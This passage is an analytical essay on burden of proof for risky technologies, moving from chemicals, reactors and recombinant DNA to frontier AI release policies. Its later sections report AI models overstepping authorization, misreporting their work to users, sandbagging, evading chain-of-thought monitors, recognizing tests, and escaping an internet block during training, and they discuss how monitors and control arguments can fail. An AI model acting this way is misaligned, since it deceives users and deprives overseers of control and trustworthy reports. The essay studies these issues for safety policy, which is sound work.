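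The Supreme Court had placed a similar burden on the federal workplace safety agency in the benzene case of 1980. Benzene causes leukemia at high doses, but the agency had little evidence about its effects at the existing limit of ten parts per million. It assumed that no dose of a carcinogen is safe and cut the limit to one part per million. Justice Stevens, in the leading opinion, held that the agency first had to show that workers more likely than not faced a significant risk under the old limit. He thought that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water was clearly not significant, but that a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing gasoline vapor might well be.

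Stevens required proof only on the balance of probabilities and allowed the agency to make cautious assumptions when it interpreted the data. But workers remained exposed while the agency looked for better evidence. Justice Marshall objected in dissent that the ruling made workers bear the burden of medical uncertainty. The agency adopted the limit of one part per million again in 1987, this time with estimates of the risk, but workers seem to have gained little from the seven-year wait.

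The European Union's REACH regulation, which took effect in 2007, moved the burden of proof to companies. Under its "no data, no market" rule, anyone who makes or imports at least one tonne of a chemical a year must register it and supply data on its hazards, with more data for larger quantities. By the last deadline for existing chemicals, in 2018, companies had registered more than 21,000 substances. Under the old American law, the EPA had required tests on only a few hundred chemicals.

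REACH is less strict than its slogan suggests. Registering a chemical does not mean that it has been approved, and the European Chemicals Agency examines only some of the files closely. German authorities who checked files on high-volume chemicals reported in 2018 that about a third lacked required information. Officials who want to restrict an ordinary chemical must still show that its risk is unacceptable. Only for certain very hazardous chemicals must companies show either that they can control the risk, or that the benefits outweigh it and there is no suitable alternative. REACH therefore moved the burden of producing evidence to companies for almost all chemicals, but moved the burden of persuasion for only a few.

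A 2016 law moved part of the burden of proof in the United States. The EPA must now reach a finding on each new chemical before production begins, and it can order tests without first showing a risk. The law also dropped the requirement that the EPA choose the least burdensome measure, and in 2024 the agency banned the one type of asbestos that companies still imported. Both changes produced information and decisions that the old law had not. The number of illnesses they have prevented is much harder to determine, because cancers caused by chemicals can take decades to appear.

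### What "reasonable assurance" means for a reactor

An American company that wants to run a reactor must satisfy the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that the reactor will be safe enough. The commission's review is meant to provide "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2024). Drafters of AI bills have since borrowed the words "reasonable assurance", so it matters how strong a standard that is.

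The question reached the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *North Anna Environmental Coalition v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1976). A Virginia power company was already digging the foundations of two reactors when geologists identified a fault in the rock beneath them. Under the regulations, it mattered whether the fault was "capable". A fault qualified if it had moved near the surface in the past 35,000 years or moved repeatedly in the past 500,000. Any movement would have damaged the soft, weathered rock above the fault, but the geologists found no damage, and even the most cautious estimate put that rock's age at more than 500,000 years.

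Opponents of the plant argued that the company had to prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt. The court disagreed because the regulations required that the plant run without "undue risk", which allows for some risk. The judges also thought the criminal standard would be too great a burden given the limited precision of earthquake science. The Commission's licensing board had read "reasonable assurance" as a clear preponderance of the evidence. The appeal board saw no need to settle the exact standard, and the court agreed, because the evidence about the rock was strong enough to meet even the opponents' version of it.

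The evidence was good, but it covered only one fault. In August 2011 a magnitude 5.8 earthquake struck about 11 miles from the plant, on a fault nobody had known about, and shook the reactors harder than their design had assumed. They shut down automatically, and inspectors found no serious damage. Proof about the first fault could not have protected the reactors from an earthquake on another, so the engineers' safety margins mattered more.

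A year before the North Anna decision, the D.C. Circuit upheld a license for a plant in Maine in *Citizens for Safe Power v. NRC* (1975), holding that the evidence was not inadequate just because it did not extend beyond present technology. According to *Nuclear Power Plant Licensing*, complying with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulations creates a presumption of reasonable assurance, which holds unless someone points to circumstances that cast doubt on it. This makes the applicant's burden much easier to carry, as long as the regulations cover the real dangers. Once a plant is running, the Commission applies the balance of probabilities in proceedings to suspend or revoke its license.

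### Building before the proof is complete

The strictness of "reasonable assurance" can also change as a project advances. In 1956 a company applied to build a reactor on Lake Erie, about 35 miles from Detroit. It was a fast breeder, an unusual design that makes more nuclear fuel than it uses. The government's advisory committee on reactor safety was noncommittal at best about its safety. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then licensed reactors, gave the company a permit to build it but not to run it.

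Three labor unions argued that the Atomic Energy Commission had to be as sure of a reactor's safety before allowing construction as before allowing operation. The Supreme Court rejected their argument in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961). It found that Congress had planned a step-by-step procedure, in which the company got a permit, built the reactor and then applied for a license to operate it. The Commission could accept less assurance at the first step because the technology was changing fast and the company might solve some of the problems during construction. Even with a license, the company would have to raise the power in stages, with a public hearing at each.

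Justice Douglas argued in dissent that once the company had spent millions, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant", because no agency wants to be responsible for a white elephant. The majority answered that the law forbade the Commission to consider the investment and that the company was building at its own risk. This is a good legal answer, but it does not show that officials can ignore a finished reactor. The dispute is about whether the same people can judge the second step as strictly as they would have judged the first.

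In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant in the reactor, melting some of the fuel. The operators were running the reactor well below full power, and no dangerous amount of radiation escaped. Douglas's supporters could say the Commission should never have been satisfied, but the accident also shows the value of going slowly. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission used a similar method for two years after the Three Mile Island accident, giving new plants a low-power license first and a full-power license later.

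### The scientists who stopped themselves

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species. The biochemist Paul Berg planned to insert DNA from a virus that causes tumors in hamsters into a species of bacteria that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and he put off the experiment.

In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to pause experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. The scientists had no evidence that such experiments had harmed anyone. No law required researchers to comply, but they appear to have done so.

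About 140 people, mostly scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center in California. They agreed to end the general pause and to match the precautions to the estimated danger. Some experiments needed little more than ordinary laboratory care, while others needed sealed laboratories or bacteria so weakened that they could hardly survive outside the laboratory. The most dangerous experiments stayed on hold. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued stricter rules for the researchers it funded.

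The agency began to relax the rules within a few years, as evidence accumulated. In one experiment, scientists put DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria and exposed mice to them. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. The original fears now look exaggerated, but the general pause had lasted only about seven months, a short delay to accept for the sake of checking.

Scientists could agree on this fairly easily because they were few, knew one another and did not yet have much money at stake. They were also judging their own work, and they left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. When Harvard planned a laboratory for the riskier experiments in 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, paused such work and asked a panel of residents to review it. The panel allowed the experiments with some extra safeguards. The scientists' judgment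 is more credible because people with no stake in the research came to a similar conclusion.

### What made a strict burden workable

A company can meet a strict burden of proof only if it knows what evidence would meet it. A drug maker can run a controlled trial, and the owner of the North Anna nuclear plant could date the rock because the regulations specified how long a fault had to have been inactive. But even an accepted test can miss a danger, as rat tests probably would have with thalidomide.

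Someone other than the applicant also has to judge the results, because the applicant controls most of the evidence. The Commission's licensing board found that the owner of North Anna had made several false statements about the fault and imposed a $60,000 penalty, which the company contested. The Commission could get independent advice from the US Geological Survey. But a separate judge can be too trusting or, like the official who blocked the heart drugs, too strict, so it helps to have other people review refusals as well as approvals.

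Graded permission lets a company gather evidence that it could not get before starting. Drug companies usually try a drug on a few volunteers before they give it to thousands of patients, and the breeder reactor had to raise its power in stages. The steps are useful only if the judge is still willing to refuse the next one. Douglas was right to worry about this, so it makes sense to settle the conditions for the next step before the company spends the money.

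Some harms appear only after release, so whoever judges a technology's safety has to keep monitoring it. The old drug law had almost no provisions for drugs already on sale, and Wardell wanted more surveillance after approval in exchange for faster decisions. British doctors discovered the harm practolol caused only after many patients had taken it. But monitoring is little use if nobody can act on the results. The maker could withdraw practolol, and the reactors at North Anna could shut down within seconds. Nobody could have recalled a dangerous microbe once it had spread, which is why the scientists at Asilomar wanted weakened bacteria before the riskier experiments began.

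## How AI developers decide when doubt remains

Unlike drug makers and reactor owners, who have to persuade an agency, developers of frontier AI models mostly judge risks for themselves, under safety policies that they wrote and can rewrite. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Many promise to halt development if a dangerous capability appears before the safeguards are ready, and to test models in a way that doesn't underestimate their capabilities. Each policy also needs a rule for what to do when tests don't settle whether a model has a dangerous capability.

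### Test-and-release or affirmative safety

Under a test-and-release rule, the developer lists the dangerous capabilities, tests the model for each, and may release it unless a test finds one. Under affirmative safety, the developer must show that the risks are below a set level before it proceeds.

| | Test-and-release | Affirmative safety |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Release | Hold |
| What someone must show | The model has a listed capability | The risk is below a set level |
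| Who must show it | Whoever suspects danger | The developer |
| Effect of an unclear result | Release | Hold |

The Monday model passes a test-and-release rule because it never completed the break-in. Under affirmative safety, the company would have to explain why a cleverer set-up or another month of trying would not have succeeded, and it can't.

In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) argue for the stricter rule. They want a regulator to name the kinds of catastrophe it worries about and set an acceptable risk for each. Their illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons and for loss of human control, and 1 in 1,000 for a sudden economic shock. They point out that other dangerous industries already work this way. In the United States, for example, a nuclear reactor's designers must show that damage to the core should occur less than once in 10,000 years.

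They also think the developer has to understand the system, not just find and fix some dangers. They quote the physicist Richard Feynman on the Challenger space shuttle. Hot gas had eroded the seals on earlier flights without causing a disaster, but the design did not allow for any erosion, so the engineers did not understand what was happening. By the same reasoning, strange behavior in an AI model should count against release even if it matches nothing on the list of dangerous capabilities and so would not prevent release under a test-and-release rule.

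The comparison with reactors is weaker than it looks because engineers can use records of pump and valve failures to help estimate how often a core will fail, and nobody has similar records for AI catastrophes. The illustrative limits also have no stated time period, and a developer would need to know whether they apply to one year or to the whole life of a model.

Developers can present their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) divide a safety case into an objective, the arguments that the developer has met it, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. In their sketch of a case, the objective is to keep the chance of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths below one in ten million a year. The scope specifies who can use the model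 and with what safeguards. It also allows for a year of improvement in the prompts and tools people use with the model, after which the developer must write a new case.

The reviewer of a safety case starts by assuming that the system is unsafe and looks for flaws in the argument. Safety cases spread through industries such as energy and transport after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, because companies that only followed design rules had little reason to look for dangers the rules missed. Critics say that safety cases can create false confidence. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do. If nobody is prepared to reject a safety case, it offers only what Whitman called moral comfort.

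### Four kinds of argument

In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer and three other researchers described four kinds of argument that a developer can use:

- Inability: the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried, or if someone tried to use it for that.
- Control: the model might be able to cause one, but the safeguards around it would prevent this.
- Trustworthiness: the model might be able to get past the safeguards, but it will behave as its developers intend.
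- Deference: people can no longer judge the model themselves, but other AI systems that they have good reason to trust judge it to be safe.

A rule-out test supports an inability argument, which is the argument that a model is not capable of causing serious harm. This is the easiest kind of safety argument to check, but it stops being true as models become more capable. A developer that says it "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability admits that this argument has failed, so it needs a different kind of safety argument.

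To support a control argument, testers can attack the safeguards and count how often the attacks succeed. Trustworthiness is harder to show because a deceptive model would also behave well in a test. Wasil and colleagues suggest checking whether the developer's tools can detect such deception. Someone could prepare 100 models that give identical answers to a set of questions, after secretly training some of them to disobey when they find no sign of monitoring. The developer would then have to identify those models by examining their internal workings. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues knew of no case in which research of this kind had meaningfully strengthened a safety argument.

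A developer that uses deference has the same problem again, since it must first show that the AI systems giving the advice are trustworthy.

### Is "prove it safe" a ban under another name?

Nobody can prove with certainty that a general-purpose model is safe, so opponents can object that a duty to prove safety is really a ban. Anthropic concedes that a mathematical guarantee of a model's safety in the real world is probably infeasible, and aims instead for a "clear and checkable argument", ideally one that sets an upper limit on the probability of a catastrophe.

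Developers can make a safety case for many models. If a model is weak, the developer only has to show that it can't cause the harm in question. A safety case also covers only a stated use, so a company that can't show that publishing a model's weights would be safe may still be able to show that it would be safe to give fifty vetted security firms access.

The objection is much stronger for the most capable models. Buhl and colleagues write that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of systems with significantly more dangerous capabilities. Very low risk limits make this even harder. Suppose a safety case puts the chance of a biological catastrophe at one in a million, but there is a 1 percent chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1 percent chance of catastrophe if so. By the reasoning of Ord and colleagues, the total chance of catastrophe is about one in 10,000, ten times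 the limit that *Affirmative safety* suggests. A regulator that applied this limit literally would probably have to refuse general release to any model with serious biological capabilities.

Some people would welcome that result because they think wrongful release would be so terrible that the developer should withhold the model until the science improves. But a regulator who wants this should call it a ban. For AI models, as for drugs and reactors, a burden of proof is less than a ban only if the developer can realistically meet it.

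### When a developer cannot rule out a danger

Developers' actual policies fall between the two designs. They set capability thresholds, as a test-and-release rule does, but a model that reaches a threshold needs stronger safeguards and does not automatically stay in-house. The policies must also cover cases where it is unclear whether a model has reached a threshold.

Anthropic's policy required stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic had not determined that the model could do this. It had clearly ruled this out for earlier models but could not for Opus 4, so it adopted the safeguards as a precaution. They included filters to block dangerous questions and answers about such weapons, and tighter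 security to prevent theft of the model's weights.

OpenAI did much the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and use a computer to carry out tasks. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It still rated the product "High" for biological and chemical capability and released it with the safeguards for that level.

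In both cases, doubt about the capability had the same effect as proof of it. This resembles the safer-way rule, except that the companies added safeguards instead of withholding the product. The threshold formula shows why this is often reasonable. Suppose that wrongful release is 100 times as bad as wrongful withholding, and that safeguards prevent 90 percent of the harm if the model is dangerous but remove 5 percent of the benefits if it is safe. Adding safeguards is then worthwhile once the chance of danger is above about 0.06 percent, and withholding becomes better than releasing with safeguards only above about 8.7 percent.

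A company can therefore be quick to add safeguards, because a false alarm does it little harm. But the result depends on how well the safeguards work. If they prevent only half of the harm, withholding becomes the better choice at about 1.9 percent. A company that treats its safeguards as sufficient makes a much larger claim than one that treats a capability as present, and it needs better evidence.

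### From "cannot rule out" to release: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before the company releases a model that reaches the High threshold. For a model that reaches the higher Critical threshold, it also requires such safeguards during development. For cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if, given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target.

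On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its model Astra. The tests were preliminary, but because of this doubt OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. It also began to monitor the model whenever it acted as an agent, including in training. On August 18, OpenAI said that a significant number of jobs were still on hold until staff could move them to more secure systems.

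Further tests soon settled the doubt. Astra scored 100 percent on a test of attacks on known software flaws. Because it might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. During this test, the model found and used two unreported flaws. In tests led by experts, it also escaped the protected area where a hardened browser runs web pages, and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated the model Critical, which justified the August precautions.

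The same document declared the safeguards sufficient, and OpenAI released the model two days later, less than four weeks after first announcing its doubt. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organizations would get the model first and paying ChatGPT customers would get it within days, but only a small group of trusted testers would have its most powerful cyber functions.

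By then OpenAI had shown that the model could do the harm, so it needed a control argument. Part of the evidence was that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once about 59 percent of the time. OpenAI also relies on separate filters, monitoring across conversations and stricter refusals for suspicious accounts, so the chance of a completed attack should be much lower. How much lower depends on whether a trick that works on the model also gets past the filters.

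"Sufficiently minimize" does not specify a level of risk, so outsiders can't calculate whether the model met the standard. The company did acknowledge that it expected the safeguards to be too strict at first, slowing or stopping some legitimate work, including work by people defending their own systems.

### The model that missed the bar: GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to add a successor model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October 2026. Astra was meant to finish complicated tasks with less human help. On September 28, the company said it would not release the model.

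OpenAI paused the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behavior. GPT-6 Astra had gone on sale even though it was already Critical in cybersecurity. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the safety team found that the new model sometimes continued with a task without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and gave users inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the new model was more deceptive than its predecessor.

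Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it reported its work to users. It had improved on what Jain called laziness, the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. CBS News quoted Jain describing a trade-off between the two. An agent that stops at every obstacle isn't much use, but one that always finds a way around them will sometimes bypass a restriction its user wanted it to respect.

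OpenAI alone judged whether the model was safe to release. Under its framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for a model, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. Jain also said the company has an "extremely high bar" for models it ships to users. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* noted that OpenAI did not say whether it would keep testing the model internally. Keeping the model from customers would not prevent another incident like the one at Hugging Face.

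Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reported that OpenAI would keep the underlying model and train it further for later versions of GPT-6. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Customers waited about seven weeks from the announcement and had GPT-6 Astra in the meantime, so even if OpenAI was wrong to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra in September, the decision did fairly little harm.

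It is harder to tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra passed the test that GPT-6.1 Astra failed. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning whether a model acts as people intend. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and honesty in such reports was one of the two concerns that had kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release. The new model may still have been much better than the canceled one. Without a published pass mark, nobody outside the company can tell whether the model had improved enough or OpenAI had changed its standard.

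### Promises to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies on Risk Reports and on published safety plans called Frontier Safety Roadmaps.

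Under the old pledge, development would stop if safeguards were inadequate. Under version 3.0, whether it stops can depend on how close the nearest competitor is, so the same evidence about a model can lead to different decisions.

A reasonable argument for this change is that if a careful company stops and a careless one soon builds an equally dangerous model, the careful company loses its influence and may prevent very little harm. But the argument covers only harm that the rival would have caused anyway, not an accident during the company's own training. It is also self-defeating when everyone uses it, because two equally advanced companies would each have a reason to continue, even if both would prefer to stop.

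OpenAI's 2025 policy has a similar exception. The company may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that relaxing them doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm and OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the rival's. This is stricter than an exception for any close race, because a rival must already have released such a system.

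AI companies could agree in advance on what to do when doubt remains. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that the largest developers jointly set a capability level beyond which further progress would require additional safety guarantees. No binding agreement of this kind exists. Anthropic has said it is willing to slow development or delay releases even at a commercial loss, but that statement does not commit it to doing so.

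The wording of a promise can also change what happens by default when doubt remains. The *Preparedness Framework* says that OpenAI will not deploy a High model *until* the risks are sufficiently minimized, so OpenAI must hold the model back if nobody can show that they are. In a policy essay of September 2026, OpenAI promised to slow or stop a system *when* proceeding "would pose an unacceptable safety risk". Read literally, this lets the work continue until someone finds the risk unacceptable. OpenAI may not have intended the two promises to have opposite results in cases of real doubt.

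OpenAI moved closer to affirmative safety that autumn. On September 28, the day OpenAI announced its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before developers continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The paper called full safety cases an aspiration because each new level of capability brings behavior that is hard to predict.

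OpenAI went further on November 18 with *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers research, internal use and public release. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that the company is introducing safety cases and requiring stronger evidence of alignment throughout training, and accepts that this will delay releases. The change puts more of the burden of producing evidence on the teams that want to proceed, but it does not settle how much evidence is enough.

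OpenAI also described a system called Control Room, which can cut off a research model's further output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. An incident on September 20 showed the need for it. A model in training got around a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alarm after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half more hours. For a control argument, the speed of the response matters as much as the quality of the alarm. After the incident, OpenAI halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days.

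### What a passed test can prove

Findings from 2026 gave testers more reason to worry that a model may recognize a test and change its behavior.

OpenAI based one test of Astra on the July attack on Hugging Face. The test gave models extremely hard hacking exercises and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 56 percent of the tests that simulated the original conditions, and Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to clarify how this test related to the model's training, and added that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

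However, Mint notes that the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra *more* likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorized simulated supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software that it depends on. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, a pre-release version of Astra did this in 29.2 percent of runs and Sol in 6.3 percent. Both sets of results may be accurate, since Astra may have learned not to cheat in situations like the Hugging Face attack without learning to stay within its instructions more generally. A developer that ran only the first test would have concluded that the new model was far safer than the old one.

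Passing a behavior test can be much weaker evidence that a model is trustworthy if an untrustworthy model can recognize the test. Suppose a trustworthy model passes 99 percent of the time and an untrustworthy one passes 20 percent of the time. If both kinds are equally likely at the start, a pass lowers the chance that the model is untrustworthy from 50 percent to about 17 percent. But if the untrustworthy model recognizes the test 90 percent of the time and always behaves well when it does, it passes 92 percent of the time, and a pass lowers the chance only to about 48 percent.

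There is some evidence that this is a practical problem. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform without being caught when testers told it to, and could sometimes evade the company's monitors while carrying out certain kinds of sabotage. These monitors read the reasoning that the model writes out before it acts. Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote there and less likely to include anything incriminating. The model was following instructions in these tests, so they don't show that it deceives people on its own initiative. But an inability argument needs to show that the model could not have hidden the capability, and Astra was able to hide capabilities in these tests.

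The same finding weakens other evidence. In a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol, which OpenAI takes as a sign of better alignment. But fewer flags are a sign of better alignment only if the monitors work equally well on both models. Suppose Sol misbehaved in 2 percent of tasks and the monitors caught 80 percent of those cases. If they caught only 40 percent of Astra's, Astra would receive half as many flags while misbehaving just as often. These invented figures are probably too pessimistic, since monitors can also look at what a model does.

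The problem arose again with GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI reported that it showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading some monitoring. Its scores on some biological tests fell slightly, although an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. thezvi suspects that the model noticed the tests and held back. That is possible, but the two sets of tests may have measured different skills, and two experts who examined the model thought it weak at devising biological threats. OpenAI rated it High for biology and began to prepare for a future model that might be Critical, which seems a sensible response to conflicting evidence.

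A model that recognizes a test can also look less safe than it is. *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*, an article in the Ukrainian outlet РБК-Україна, describes an OpenAI study of models that often reason about how someone will grade them. These models obeyed warnings more often in real work than in similar tests, perhaps because they treated the tests as puzzles to beat. The tests were therefore a poor guide to how the models behaved in use, and a developer can't correct for the error without knowing whether the tests made a model look more or less safe.

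OpenAI now recommends combining fixed tests, observation of models in real use, and AI agents that search for misbehavior. Each can catch some failures that the others miss. Only the fixed tests and the searching agents are available before anyone uses the model, so the developer has to make its first decision without the best evidence, which comes from real use. This is another reason to release in stages.

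Tests can still show that a model can do something dangerous, as they did when Astra broke out of a hardened browser, but they are becoming less reliable for showing that a model can't or won't.

### The developer as judge

When the evidence is weak, the decision depends more on the developer's judgment, and the developer has money at stake. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, it was raising funds at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and Anthropic was days away from selling shares to the public. Inc. Russia, summarizing an Axios investigation, reports that some researchers at the two companies fear commercial interests and competition could influence release decisions.

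The GPT-6.1 Astra decision shows that a company can hold back its own product. But OpenAI made that decision after a summer of embarrassing incidents, when another could have hurt it more than a late update would. The company was also already selling GPT-6 Astra. A harder test would be holding back a model far ahead of the competition, as Anthropic did when it limited Claude Mythos to approved organizations.

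A conflict of interest matters more when the standard is vague. An executive who wants to release a model can't easily argue with a rule that testers must not get past the safeguards more than once in 1,000 attempts. But if the rule requires safeguards to "sufficiently" minimize the risk, a hopeful executive and a worried one can read the same report and honestly disagree. According to Buhl and colleagues, an independent party typically reviews a safety case before it reaches the decision-makers.

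On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced safety agreements with four outside groups. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* names them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, they can examine unreleased models, training data, source code and monitoring systems. Apollo, for example, will look for signs that models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and check whether the safeguards would detect this.

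In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) that the evaluators' access is very narrow and that only two of the groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the groups can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, one of the evaluators, Apollo must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which is likely to discourage employees who have something awkward to report. OpenAI answers that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

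The terms for publishing are better than those for access. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove information because it is confidential, but not simply because it is unfavorable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

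These assessments initially focus on training and internal use. They may show the public much more clearly how OpenAI handles doubt, and a damaging report could make a release very hard to defend. But an outside assessor's job is to report what it finds, and under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject even its own advisory group's recommendations on safeguards.

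## How governments assign the burden for AI models

Governments, unlike outside evaluators, can forbid a developer to release a model until it proves the model is safe, but few have done so. Most AI laws enacted so far let developers release models without such proof, and mainly require them to publish safety rules and follow them. But in June 2026 the US government used export regulations to force a leading model off the market three days after its release.

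### The bill that kept changing its standard

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047, a bill about AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Under its first version, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, the developer had to reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one, allowing a margin for safety and for changes that others might later make to the model. Hazardous capabilities included significant help with weapons that could cause mass casualties, or with cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage.

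The bill's determination was a rule-out test. A developer that couldn't make it had to be able to shut the model down, protect it from theft, follow a written safety plan and certify its compliance to a new state agency under penalty of perjury. With those measures in place, it could still release the model if its safeguards left no "unreasonable risk" of disaster. The company with the Monday model would have needed these extra safeguards if the break-in might do damage on that scale, because it could not have made the determination.

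By the summer, amendments had removed the determination. The bill now required every developer it covered to adopt a safety plan giving "reasonable assurance" that its model did not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, though this did not mean full or practical certainty. The same phrase applies to nuclear reactors, but a reactor's owner can usually satisfy it by complying with detailed regulations. AI developers had no such regulations, so even a careful lawyer would have struggled to say when a company had enough evidence.

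In August, after objections from the industry, legislators replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in lawsuits over accidents. The change shifted the test from what the developer's evidence shows to what the developer did. Suppose a court would tolerate a 1 percent chance that a model is dangerous, but even the best available tests leave a 2 percent chance. A developer that ran all of them would lack reasonable assurance but may still have taken reasonable care, unless a careful developer would not have released the model.

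The change mattered less than it might have, because the final bill also banned releases that carried an unreasonable risk. But the state's attorney general would have had to prove a violation in court, and could have sought the main penalties only if the violation had caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, regardless of how people used them. He also said it could give the public a false sense of security because smaller models might prove just as dangerous.

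### What the states enacted

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It requires a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model above the same computing threshold to publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The developer must follow the framework, publish a report with each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. A violation can cost up to $1 million. The law contains no test of whether a model is safe enough to release.

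Under SB 53, the company could release the Monday model unless its own framework prohibited the release. It could also change the framework, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore makes a developer's voluntary commitments enforceable but allows the developer to weaken them later.

New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendments, which closely followed California's law, removed the ban. The amended law still requires large developers to publish a framework and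 report incidents, starting in January 2027.

The ban would have handled doubt fairly well. The state would have had to prove that the risk was unreasonable, but not that a disaster was likely. A court could have found a 5 percent chance of a hundred deaths unreasonable without deciding whether the model was actually capable of causing them. Without the ban, New York can punish a developer for breaking its own rules or misreporting a danger, but the law gives the state no general power to stop a release for being too dangerous.

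Illinois has since enacted its own framework law, SB 315. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants federal rules for AI, calls the state laws necessary steps. But it points out in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that they do not guarantee a developer's framework is adequate.

### Europe's condition for going ahead

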